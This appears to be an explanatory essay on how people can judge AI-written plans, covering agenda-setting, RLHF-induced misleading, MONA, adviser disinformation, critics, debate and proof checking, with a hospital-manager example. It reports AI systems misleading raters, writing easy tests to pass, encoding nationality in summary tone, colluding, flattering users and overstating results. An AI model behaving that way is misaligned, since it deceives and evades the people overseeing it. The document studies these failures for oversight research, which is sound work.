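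Wentworth gave Christiano a different explanation of why some fields are easy to judge. He argued that mathematics, physics and computer science have precise formulations of their main concepts, and that judging gets harder where such formulations are missing. Alignment research does not yet have them. Christiano replied that people recognise a good formulation much more easily than they come up with one, so the gap would help researchers find the missing formulations too.

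In a similar exchange about cryptography, Christiano said there was basically no question that recognising a good encryption system is easier than designing one. A critic asked him to count the effort that went into learning how to recognise one. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the attacks that a cipher has to withstand. The critic guessed that once they had that knowledge, designing AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, took perhaps a tenth as much work. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure.

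Under this objection, verification includes learning what to look for. Checking a new design may be easy when people already know that, but when they have to discover it, learning to judge designs may be most of the work of making a good one. Alignment research seems closer to the second situation, at least for systems much more capable than people, because nobody has yet seen how such systems fail.

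Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give a more detailed sceptical case. They assume that the AIs doing the research are not deliberately sabotaging it. The research would end in an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the next AI system is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that such an assessment could pass extensive human checks and still be badly wrong.

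Researchers cannot give a dangerous system the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real system. Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and their only serious risk of error is that the theory is false, the chance is 20%. A reviewer could check every paper carefully and still miss the mistake of treating their errors as independent.

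Human researchers face these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to notice, partly because they may not resemble human ones. For instance, an AI running a test for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the system being studied. AIs doing research may also have training data and methods in common, which would make them more likely to make the same errors.

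Other sciences have recovered from mistakes of judgement. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a supposed substance that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover their mistake only by releasing a dangerous system. Carlsmith would reply that engineers often use a thorough understanding of earlier tests to predict cases where failure would be unacceptable, as they do with rockets and nuclear plants. The disagreement is then about whether tests on weaker AI systems will allow similar predictions about stronger ones.

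Existing evidence does not settle this. In experiments by Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues, AI agents outperformed human researchers, but on problems with an automatic score, the kind Carlsmith considers easiest to judge. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder test, in which non-experts would use AI assistance to judge work that experts can already evaluate, and researchers would compare the two sets of judgements. The result would still depend on the experts being right, but it would show how far assistance can make up for missing knowledge.

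### What makes the gap small

Four features help predict whether judging a plan will be about as hard as making one. If feedback is slow, judges rarely learn which of their earlier choices were mistakes. If a plan allows only one attempt, they have to rely on a forecast because they cannot test the plan first. If the goals are unclear, they have no standard to judge by. If the plan has many interacting parts, a judge who understands each part may still not foresee their combined effect.

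These features are a better guide than a field's reputation for rigour. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI research systems by what checks their results. Proof-checking software is the strongest check, followed by tests a computer can run and physical experiments. Human judgement and the opinions of AI models come near the bottom. Even a physical experiment may need interpretation. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of new compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

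The manager's fast track has these features only to a small degree. She can see within weeks whether patients with minor injuries move through faster, and she can stop if they don't. Early discharge involves the wards, the pharmacy, transport and patients' families, and some of its harm may appear only when frail patients return to hospital a month later. It also requires her to weigh one patient's comfort against another's wait.

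A small gap does not mean she should write the plan herself. The scientists who designed the gym programmes could not be sure which would work, and her own ideas about early discharge would be as uncertain as the AI system's. She could make the plan easier to judge by starting with one ward, counting the patients who come back within 30 days, and deciding beforehand how many returns would make her stop.

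## Proposers that know more than the judge or want something else

So far, the hospital manager's mistakes have come from misreading plans that an honest AI system showed her. But a proposer can also influence what she sees, and it can get her to pick the plan it prefers even when she misreads nothing.

### Power over the menu

Suppose she has to decide how many inpatients go home before ten each morning. At the moment none do. She would like five, because about that many have relatives who can collect them, and she likes a plan less the further it is from five. The AI system was rewarded in training only for shorter waits, so it pushes for nine whenever it can. It offers her a plan for nine, which she can only accept or reject. She accepts, because nine is four away from her preferred number, while rejecting the plan would leave her at zero, which is five away.

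This is the agenda-setter model, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978 to explain how officials who want large budgets get them past voters who want smaller ones. The manager judges the plan with perfect accuracy, knowing exactly what it does and how much she likes it, but she still gets only a fifth of the possible improvement. More options from the same system may not help. If it offers her plans for nine, eleven and twelve, she may feel that she is choosing the outcome, but she will still pick nine.

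Her fallback matters more. If she could write a workable plan for three early discharges herself, she would reject any plan more than two away from her ideal of five, so the system could get her to accept at most seven. Being able to plan unaided therefore protects her even if she never uses her own plan. She could also change "nine" to "five" in the system's plan, but that works only for the parts she understands well enough to edit.

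A rival proposer can have the same effect. Suppose a second system, whose training penalised readmissions, favours two early discharges. If the first system offers nine and the second offers two, she picks two because it is closer to her preferred five. The first system would do better to offer seven, but the second could then win with four, and the first could win with five. At five, neither can improve its position. If the second system favoured eight instead, it could offer eight and win. The first could beat that only by offering seven or fewer, which it likes less than eight, so competition helps her most when the rivals' preferences lie on opposite sides of hers.

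It also fails if the two systems collude. On a single question, opposed systems have little to trade, since each gains only what the other loses. They can trade if there is a second question, such as how many shifts to move to the evening. She again wants five, and the current number is zero. The second system favours nine and the first favours two, but the first cares mostly about discharges and the second mostly about shifts. If each stops competing on the question it cares less about, she gets nine on both. Two copies of one model would both offer nine from the start, without needing a bargain.

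### Who decides when someone else signs

The agenda-setter model assumes that the manager knows all she needs to know. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over what happens. A boss with formal authority who doesn't know which project is best will usually follow an informed subordinate, because picking blindly could be disastrous.

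In their model, the boss learns which project suits her best with probability E, and the subordinate learns which suits him with probability e. With probability α, his favourite is as good for her as her own. If her best project is worth B, she can expect

B × [E + (1 − E) × e × α],

before subtracting the cost of finding out. Say the manager understands the options well enough to choose for herself 20% of the time, the AI system identifies its favourite 90% of the time, and α is 0.7. She signs every plan, but the system's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. She can expect about 70% of B, compared with 20% if she had to rely on what she found out herself.

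So deferring can benefit her greatly while leaving her little influence over the outcome. This result assumes that a plan that suits only the proposer leaves her no worse off than no plan. If such a plan instead harmed her as much as a good one helps her, following the system whenever she is uninformed would benefit her only if α were above one half.

Aghion and Tirole also found a drawback to close supervision: a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. This may not apply to an AI system, but their point about overload probably does, since a manager who must approve forty plans in a week will understand fewer of them.

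### What training on approval teaches

A proposer's aims come partly from its training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. This rewards answers that look good to raters, whether or not they are good.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how people judged a small model's work before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, which they could check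 by running their own tests. The researchers used two different reward models for the reading task.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong work that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
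| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. On the reading task with the first reward, judges did worse than chance. The trained model backed wrong answers with plausible invented statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Its wrong programs were more tangled and harder to read, and could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier.

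The selection formula treated judging accuracy as fixed. Here accuracy fell because the work being judged had changed, even though the judges were no less capable. Training had rewarded whatever the judges would miss, so this error differs from honest selection error, which comes from the judge's own misreadings.

However, the experiment has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* and found that the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, which was too little to answer most questions. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When they gave both models the full story, used a newer model and added a prompt to reason first, accuracy rose together with the reward. They reran only one of the three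 set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

The original researchers replied that such truncation is common, and that real raters don't have time to check long articles either. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) had interpreted their result as a sudden jump to a persuasive style that a flawed reward happens to favour. The rerun suggests instead that the model could improve only its argument because it had no way to find out the right answer.

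The experiment is therefore poor evidence about careful training, but it may be better evidence about judges like the manager. If she approves queue-rule plans but can't tell what makes one work, a system trained on her approval gets the same kind of reward as the reading model did. The comparison is imperfect because her AI system may have the answer, which the reading model lacked.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products, where the feedback came from users instead of paid raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable. Such flattery is easy to notice, but it is harder to spot when a plan plays down a drawback its reader already wants to ignore.

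Asking the system whether it is sure may not help either. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a model may treat a request to reconsider as evidence that its first answer was wrong, and give way even to a person who is mistaken. If the manager questions the early-discharge plan and gets a revised one, she can't tell from the revision alone whether the model corrected a fault or just gave way.

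### MONA and the limits of foresight

MONA, the training method that rewards each action using an overseer's forecast, deals with one kind of cheating, which Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step reward hacking*. In this kind, an agent earns undeserved reward through a strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Because MONA leaves out later rewards, the agent has no incentive to take an early step merely to set up a later one.

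In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded when it passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. The MONA version earned less reward but did better on thorough held-out tests. A planning system that proposes its own measures of success could likewise choose easy ones. It could propose counting the patients who leave before ten, a number that is easy to raise, and omit how many come back.

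Another experiment shows that a proposer can hide information in its tone. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each application from its summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had an extremely low margin. Neither summary would have alerted a reader looking for nationality. The MONA version did not learn this code.

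MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues state that their agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. A complete plan for the emergency department, submitted in one document, can count as a single step, and the training would then do nothing to stop the system from writing a plan that merely looks good. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which for the manager might mean approving one ward's changes at a time.

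MONA also makes the agent's performance depend on the overseer's foresight. In its strictest form, the overseer works out how she would finish the job herself and rewards actions that would help her do so. The agent can then hardly plan better than she does. Farquhar and colleagues generally prefer that she predict how useful an action will be if the *agent* carries on, because, they say, plans are easier to evaluate than to generate and execute. So how much MONA can add to her unaided ability depends on the generation-verification gap.

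An overseer can't make up for weak foresight by rewarding whatever works. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval of each summary depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The trained model learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real result and bases the reward on it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

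Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested imperfect overseers in a toy world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These trials ran for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million originally, so too little training may explain much of the shortfall.

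### Advisers who compete to be chosen

The two rival systems in the discharge example had to offer something close to what the manager wanted because she could see how far each offer was from five. Rivalry works differently when the person choosing can't tell which adviser is right. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments on this with 802 people.

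Participants bet on whether a lottery would come up black or white. Each round, they hired one of two computer-controlled advisers, who both knew the odds, but they also saw the other's advice. The honest adviser always reported the true odds. The strategic adviser was honest when hired, but when it was passed over and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with moderate confidence.

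The theory behind this strategy assumes that a client's trust in each adviser is multiplied, after every round, by the square of the probability that the adviser gave to the actual result, and then rescaled so that the two shares add up to one. Suppose the hired adviser has 80% of the client's trust, the other has 20%, and black has a 40% chance. If both advisers say 40%, their shares don't change. But if the ignored adviser declares that black is certain and black comes up, its share becomes

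0.2 × 1² / (0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.4²) = 61%,

and it gets the job. The lie has a 40% chance of success, and near the end of the game an adviser that is already losing has little to fear from being wrong.

People moved towards the strategic adviser as the rounds went by, although in one experiment the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Groups of five that voted and pairs that talked it over moved the same way. The effect was strongest when the evidence was weakest. Participants were most likely to switch when they had just lost a bet the other adviser had advised against.

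Clients lost no money by switching advisers. The strategic adviser told the truth once hired, and Kurvers and colleagues designed the game so that every way of choosing paid the same on average. The experiments therefore show that lying can win an adviser influence, but they don't show that it harms clients. In earlier studies, people playing the adviser tended to exaggerate when ignored rather than contradict the evidence outright. Still, a hospital that replaces its planning system after every bad month would reward the system it isn't using for bold disagreement, especially on questions like early discharge, where one month's figures are weak evidence.

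AI proposers can exaggerate even without a rival. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the best achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, but their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch could measure the gain itself, whereas a manager reading a forecast has only the write-up until someone carries out the plan.

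If the system inflates all its forecasts by the same amount, she will still rank its plans correctly, but she may adopt one when her own plan, or no change, would have been better. If it inflates its forecasts for the weaker plans most, perhaps because those plans have more flaws to hide, she may also rank the plans incorrectly.

### Rivals, penalties and refusals

Using several proposers is the most familiar remedy and the one that depends most on the proposers not colluding. It also requires that they have opposed aims and that the judge can tell which offer serves her better. Kurvers and colleagues suspect that adding more advisers would push the advisers' best strategy even further from the truth, because each would have to work harder to stand out. That seems a real danger for forecasts and a smaller one for things the manager can read directly in the plan, such as how many patients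 would go home.

Another approach is to penalize a proposer when its plan turns out badly. For example, if getting nine early discharges accepted instead of five is worth 4 points to the proposer, and the manager later detects the manipulation one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 40 points to deter it. This works without a rival, and collusion isn't a problem, if ordinary hospital records reveal the harm. But if she relies on a second AI system to investigate, the two systems must not collude.

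Deciding who should bear the penalty is harder. A fine on the company that supplies the system could give it a reason to build a more honest one. Feeding the penalty back into the system's training would make its reward depend on outcomes, which MONA rules out, and the system might learn to avoid detection rather than harm. A later penalty also cannot undo a plan that has already closed the emergency department.

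The manager could also refuse any plan she can't follow. This works with a single proposer, so it doesn't depend on whether several would collude. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying the idea with chess advisers that might secretly want the player to lose, much as *Deception Chess* later did with human advisers. The paper reported no results, but it suggested that if players did best by following only advice they could understand, the same rule might be the key to dealing with far more powerful systems.

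They also gave an example in which refusing advice is a mistake. A prize lies behind one of ten doors, and an adviser who knows which one has a 20% chance of being friendly. Someone who ignores the advice wins 10% of the time, while someone who follows it wins 20%, even though the adviser is probably hostile. But a hostile adviser in this game can only make the player miss the prize, whereas a hostile adviser's plan for a hospital could leave it much worse off than no plan.

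Refusal also affects honest proposers. Miller and colleagues point out that a friendly adviser has to suggest moves that are strong and also look strong to the player, and that a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. Demanding an explanation also gives the proposer another chance to persuade. The reading model's arguments were explanations, and they helped get its wrong answers approved. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make single-step cheating more likely. An explanation is more useful if it commits the system to a claim the manager can check without its help, such as which patients would wait longer tonight under the new queue rule.

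Refusing works best when she announces a rule beforehand and keeps to it. In the discharge example, if she has said she will reject anything above six and does so, the system does better by offering six than by offering more and ending up with zero. But once the system has proposed a plan for nine, she is better off accepting it than having no plan, and a system that has learned she gives in will keep offering nine.

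## Tools that help people judge plans

AI systems can also help the hospital manager judge plans that other AI systems write. If software checks a proof for her, she mainly has to judge whether the proof is about the right claim, whereas a clearer display of a plan still requires her to judge the whole plan herself.

### Proofs that a computer checks

OpenAI released some of its October proofs in the language Lean. Lean's *kernel* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept a theorem without following its proof.

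In August 2026, AI agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents worked largely on their own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. A person reading one line a second would need 150 days without a break to read them all. Andrew Wiles presented the original proof in 1993. Specialists checked it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a gap, and Wiles then spent about a year repairing it.

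Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics for the Lean proof and no code except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually had other agents check that each one was true before working on it. These checks caught several false statements early.

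The company Axiom Math ran a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long and was written by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to depart from the published record in 34 notable places and found many minor slips.

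Both teams directed work they could not have done nearly as quickly alone. They chose the goal, and the kernel let them confirm that the agents had reached it. But each theorem already had a human proof for the agents to follow, and mathematicians had agreed for decades on what the theorem meant.

People still have to check the formal statement. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, which can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and multiplication. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, Van Doorn (2019) set out to write only the statement in Lean. That still required defining 26 exceptional groups, several by listing generators and the equations they satisfy. If one definition were wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

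The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises readers to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. For the strictest check, someone they trust writes the statement in a separate file, and a program called comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. Comparator can also run the proof through several independently written kernels, so a bug in one is not enough to let a false proof through. Anthropic used comparator to confirm that the agents had proved the version of Fermat's theorem in Lean's main community library.

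The manager could use a proof assistant to check the software in the queue-rule plan. People have used such tools to verify compilers and operating systems, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* points out. A proof that the software never puts a patient with chest pain behind one with a sprained ankle would cover all billion or more possible inputs. But software that deletes patients with chest pain from the queue also satisfies that rule, so she would need a second rule that everyone who arrives stays in the queue until a doctor sees them or they leave.

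Ordinary software tests cover less than a proof does, but a few realistic ones can catch a mistake in the rules that a proof would miss. Each test covers only one case, so a program can pass them all and still be unfinished, as happened in the Waypoint experiment. But the manager can write a test by describing a typical evening and the order in which she would want doctors to see the patients. If the software deletes a patient, the test fails, even if she never thought to forbid deletion.

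### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic reads a plan and points out its flaws to a human judge. The judge then only has to confirm each flaw, which Christiano expected to be easy in most cases.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques written by a language model help people find flaws in summaries of texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques also helped with summaries that human writers had made deliberately misleading. But the models seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques did not mention.

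In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Programmers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The manager, by contrast, may reject a good plan if a critic invents a flaw in the mathematics of the queue rule, because she can't tell that the flaw is imaginary.

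A person judging plans also has to decide what to conclude when an AI critic finds nothing wrong. Suppose 30% of plans have a serious flaw, and the critic catches 80% of these and never raises a false alarm. About 8% of the plans it passes will still have a serious flaw. If the critic is a copy of the model that proposed the plans and tends to miss the same flaws, it might catch only 20% of the flawed plans. About 26% of the plans it passes would then be seriously flawed, only slightly less than the original 30%.

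A critic's silence doesn't by itself show that a plan is sound. Its value as evidence depends on how often the critic finds real flaws, which is hard to measure because nobody can count the flaws that everyone missed. The manager could plant flaws in old plans and count how many the critic reports, as Carlsmith suggests for philosophical arguments. But people can only plant flaws they can think of, and the critic may do worse on others. A critic that shares the proposer's goal could also deliberately withhold flaws it finds.

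### One lookup instead of 1,024

If a critic objects and the proposer disagrees, the manager may not know whom to believe. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested that the two systems should argue until she can decide, and that training should reward whichever one convinces her.

Suppose a plan has 1,024 costs. The proposer claims they add up to £2,000,000, and the critic claims £2,050,000. The manager asks the proposer for the total of each half of the list. It gives £900,000 for the first 512 items and £1,100,000 for the rest. The critic accepts the £900,000 but puts the rest at £1,150,000. The manager sets the agreed half aside and has the systems split the disputed half the same way.

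Each split halves the number of disputed items, so ten splits reduce 1,024 items to one, the yearly cost of taxis for discharged patients. The proposer says £12,000 and the critic says £62,000. The person judging the plan looks at the taxi company's quote, and the proposer loses because it is for £62,000.

The method works because two correct halves can't add up to an incorrect total. A proposer that starts with a false total has to give a false figure for at least one half at every split, and a critic that can add correctly can identify which one to challenge. A million items would take 20 splits and only one lookup. But the lookup proves only that the proposer's total was wrong. The critic's total could be wrong too, if both systems made the same mistake in a half they agreed on.

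The same procedure can check a long computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debaters can repeatedly split the record of a computation in half until they disagree about only one step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way, whereas she would be limited to NP if she could only check certificates. PSPACE includes the question of whether any sequence of actions in a planning model leads to an unsafe state. So in theory, a short debate could settle a universal claim about safety, as long as the claim is about the planning model.

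### Questions to a single prover

A judge can sometimes do this with only one AI system. In an *interactive proof*, a checker tests an untrusted prover with questions that the prover can't predict. Suppose the manager is colour-blind, and a system with a camera tells her that two otherwise identical cards have different colours. She hides the cards, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. She repeats this ten times. If the cards are the same colour, the system can only guess, and its chance of getting all ten answers right is 1 in 1,024. If it does get them all right, she has good reason to believe that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

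In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. He built on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The method translates a question into algebra, so the question must have an exact formal statement. A debate can instead end with an ordinary question for a person to answer, such as what a quote says.

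People also make mistakes when they carry out checks. If the manager misremembers what she did with the cards one time in 20, an honest system has about a 40% chance of seeming to fail at least once in ten rounds. She could lower the pass mark to eight out of ten. An honest system would then pass about 99% of the time, and one that guesses would pass about 5%. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore depend on both how good the checks are and how often people make mistakes.

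### Flaws that neither side can find

The critic in the budget dispute could win because it could identify which half was wrong. Sometimes both debaters know that an argument contains an error but neither can find it. In *Debate update*, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe running into this problem, which they called *obfuscated arguments*, in practice debates between people.

A dishonest debater could claim that 1,022,117 (1,009 × 1,013) is prime. It would divide the possible factors into ranges and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. An honest opponent would find 1,009 and attack the range that contains it. But if the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, both debaters can tell that one of the ranges must contain a factor, but neither can find it. The honest debater has to guess which range to attack, and loses if it guesses wrong.

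A proposer could do something similar with the early-discharge plan by supporting its forecast with hundreds of plausible claims about wards and shifts. The critic might be confident that the forecast is too optimistic, because similar ones have failed before, but be unable to say which claim is wrong. The manager can't simply accept this objection, because a dishonest critic could make it about any plan.

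Irving, Christiano and Amodei's debate method assumes that the honest debater has enormous computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) removes that assumption, but requires the debaters to write out the complete argument instead of only the disputed part.

In the method that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced in 2025, one system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that part until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

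For the 600-digit number, the prover might divide the possible factors into four ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. The estimator can assign each range an equal chance of being the only one that contains a factor. Each of the four claims then has a 75% chance of being true, while the claim that the number is prime has no chance. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and bets that 75% is too low. It gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, so on average it gains nothing from the false argument, even though the estimator hasn't found the flaw.

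Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can always keep a dishonest prover's average gain close to zero without using vastly more computing power than the prover, as long as each claim has only a few parts. But to do well, an honest prover has to know whether each part of its argument is true, and the argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, most of the studies would still support it even if a tenth of them all turned out to be flawed. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct is much less stable. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the argument has a 63% chance of failing.

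Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, here called k, which is the most that the chance of error can multiply between the parts and the claim they support. If the argument has d levels, the honest prover can count on an average reward of at least

1 / k^(d+1).

In the budget dispute, k is 2 because an error in either half makes the total wrong. With ten levels and up to 1 at stake in the final round, the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048. The method is guaranteed to take less work than reading the whole argument only if k is much smaller than the number of parts at each step, and here both numbers are 2. The budget doesn't need the method, because its critic can add up the figures. But a plan that fails if any one of its many steps fails may have the same instability without such an easy check.

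Stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the conclusion. The judge then has to know whether the evidence is independent. In the example of the ten safety papers, the mistake was to treat them as independent evidence when they all relied on one theory. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open how often such evidence exists in practice. When a reader asked what would happen if human judges had a systematic bias, Irving replied that this was a big issue and gave people's optimism about new safety schemes as an example. He also said that the estimator needs to know what the prover knows, so the method may fail if the prover is a much stronger model.

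Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. A judge could already guard against them by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to do that without also losing honest arguments that are long and fragile. She said the new method doesn't solve their original examples.

The theory also does not ensure that AI systems will learn to play the game well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts, and the systems settled into strategies that did not lead to the truth. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. But their models had only about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

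### Trials with human judges

The newest large trial used a simpler form of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

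In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the false statement half the time. Some debate participants then discussed the question in small groups, and the researchers worked out what groups would have decided by voting.

| What people judged from | Correct before | Correct after |
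|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Going by the percentages, only about 92 people judged a debate alone and 80 questioned an adviser, so chance could easily explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. If the statements had been pairs of plans, the judging accuracy ρ would be about 0.24 for one person after a debate and 0.46 for a weighted vote. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The manager may gain more from asking several colleagues to read the debate and vote separately than from discussing it with them.

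The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage. Someone who always trusted this adviser would be right exactly half the time, whereas a real adviser may be right far more often. The comparison therefore shows how well people resist bad advice, not how much they would gain from a typical AI system.

Earlier trials had found larger effects when the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they had not read, and debaters could quote from it to prove a point. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to one adviser. Carro and colleagues note that when debaters have no such extra information, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This suggests debate would help the manager more with the 10,000 patient records she hasn't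 read than with queueing theory, which she never learned.

AI judges did not benefit in the same way. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. A manager who hands the judging to a cheaper model can't assume that debate will help it as much as it would help a person. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* argues that having the systems cooperate instead helps weak judges, because it reduces a dispute to simple points they can check and makes the outcome depend less on which system is more persuasive.

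Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the ability gap grows, using four games in which a weaker AI model tries to oversee a stronger one. In one game the overseer judges a debate, and in another it looks for a backdoor in code. For an overall gap of 400 points on the chess rating scale, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, even with intermediate models to help. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, success rates fell in all four games as the gap widened. No people took part, so the figures don't show how far ahead of the manager a proposer can be, but they suggest that even the best of these methods may fail about half the time at a gap that chess players would call large.

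### Displays that make errors easier to find

The simplest aid is to show the judge the same work more clearly. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, running three studies with 12 people each. They used an AI agent that browses the web and leaves a *trace*, a record of its steps and its reasons for them.

The first used the agent's ordinary display. In one task, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, one person believed a log entry showing that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, when the basket contained two.

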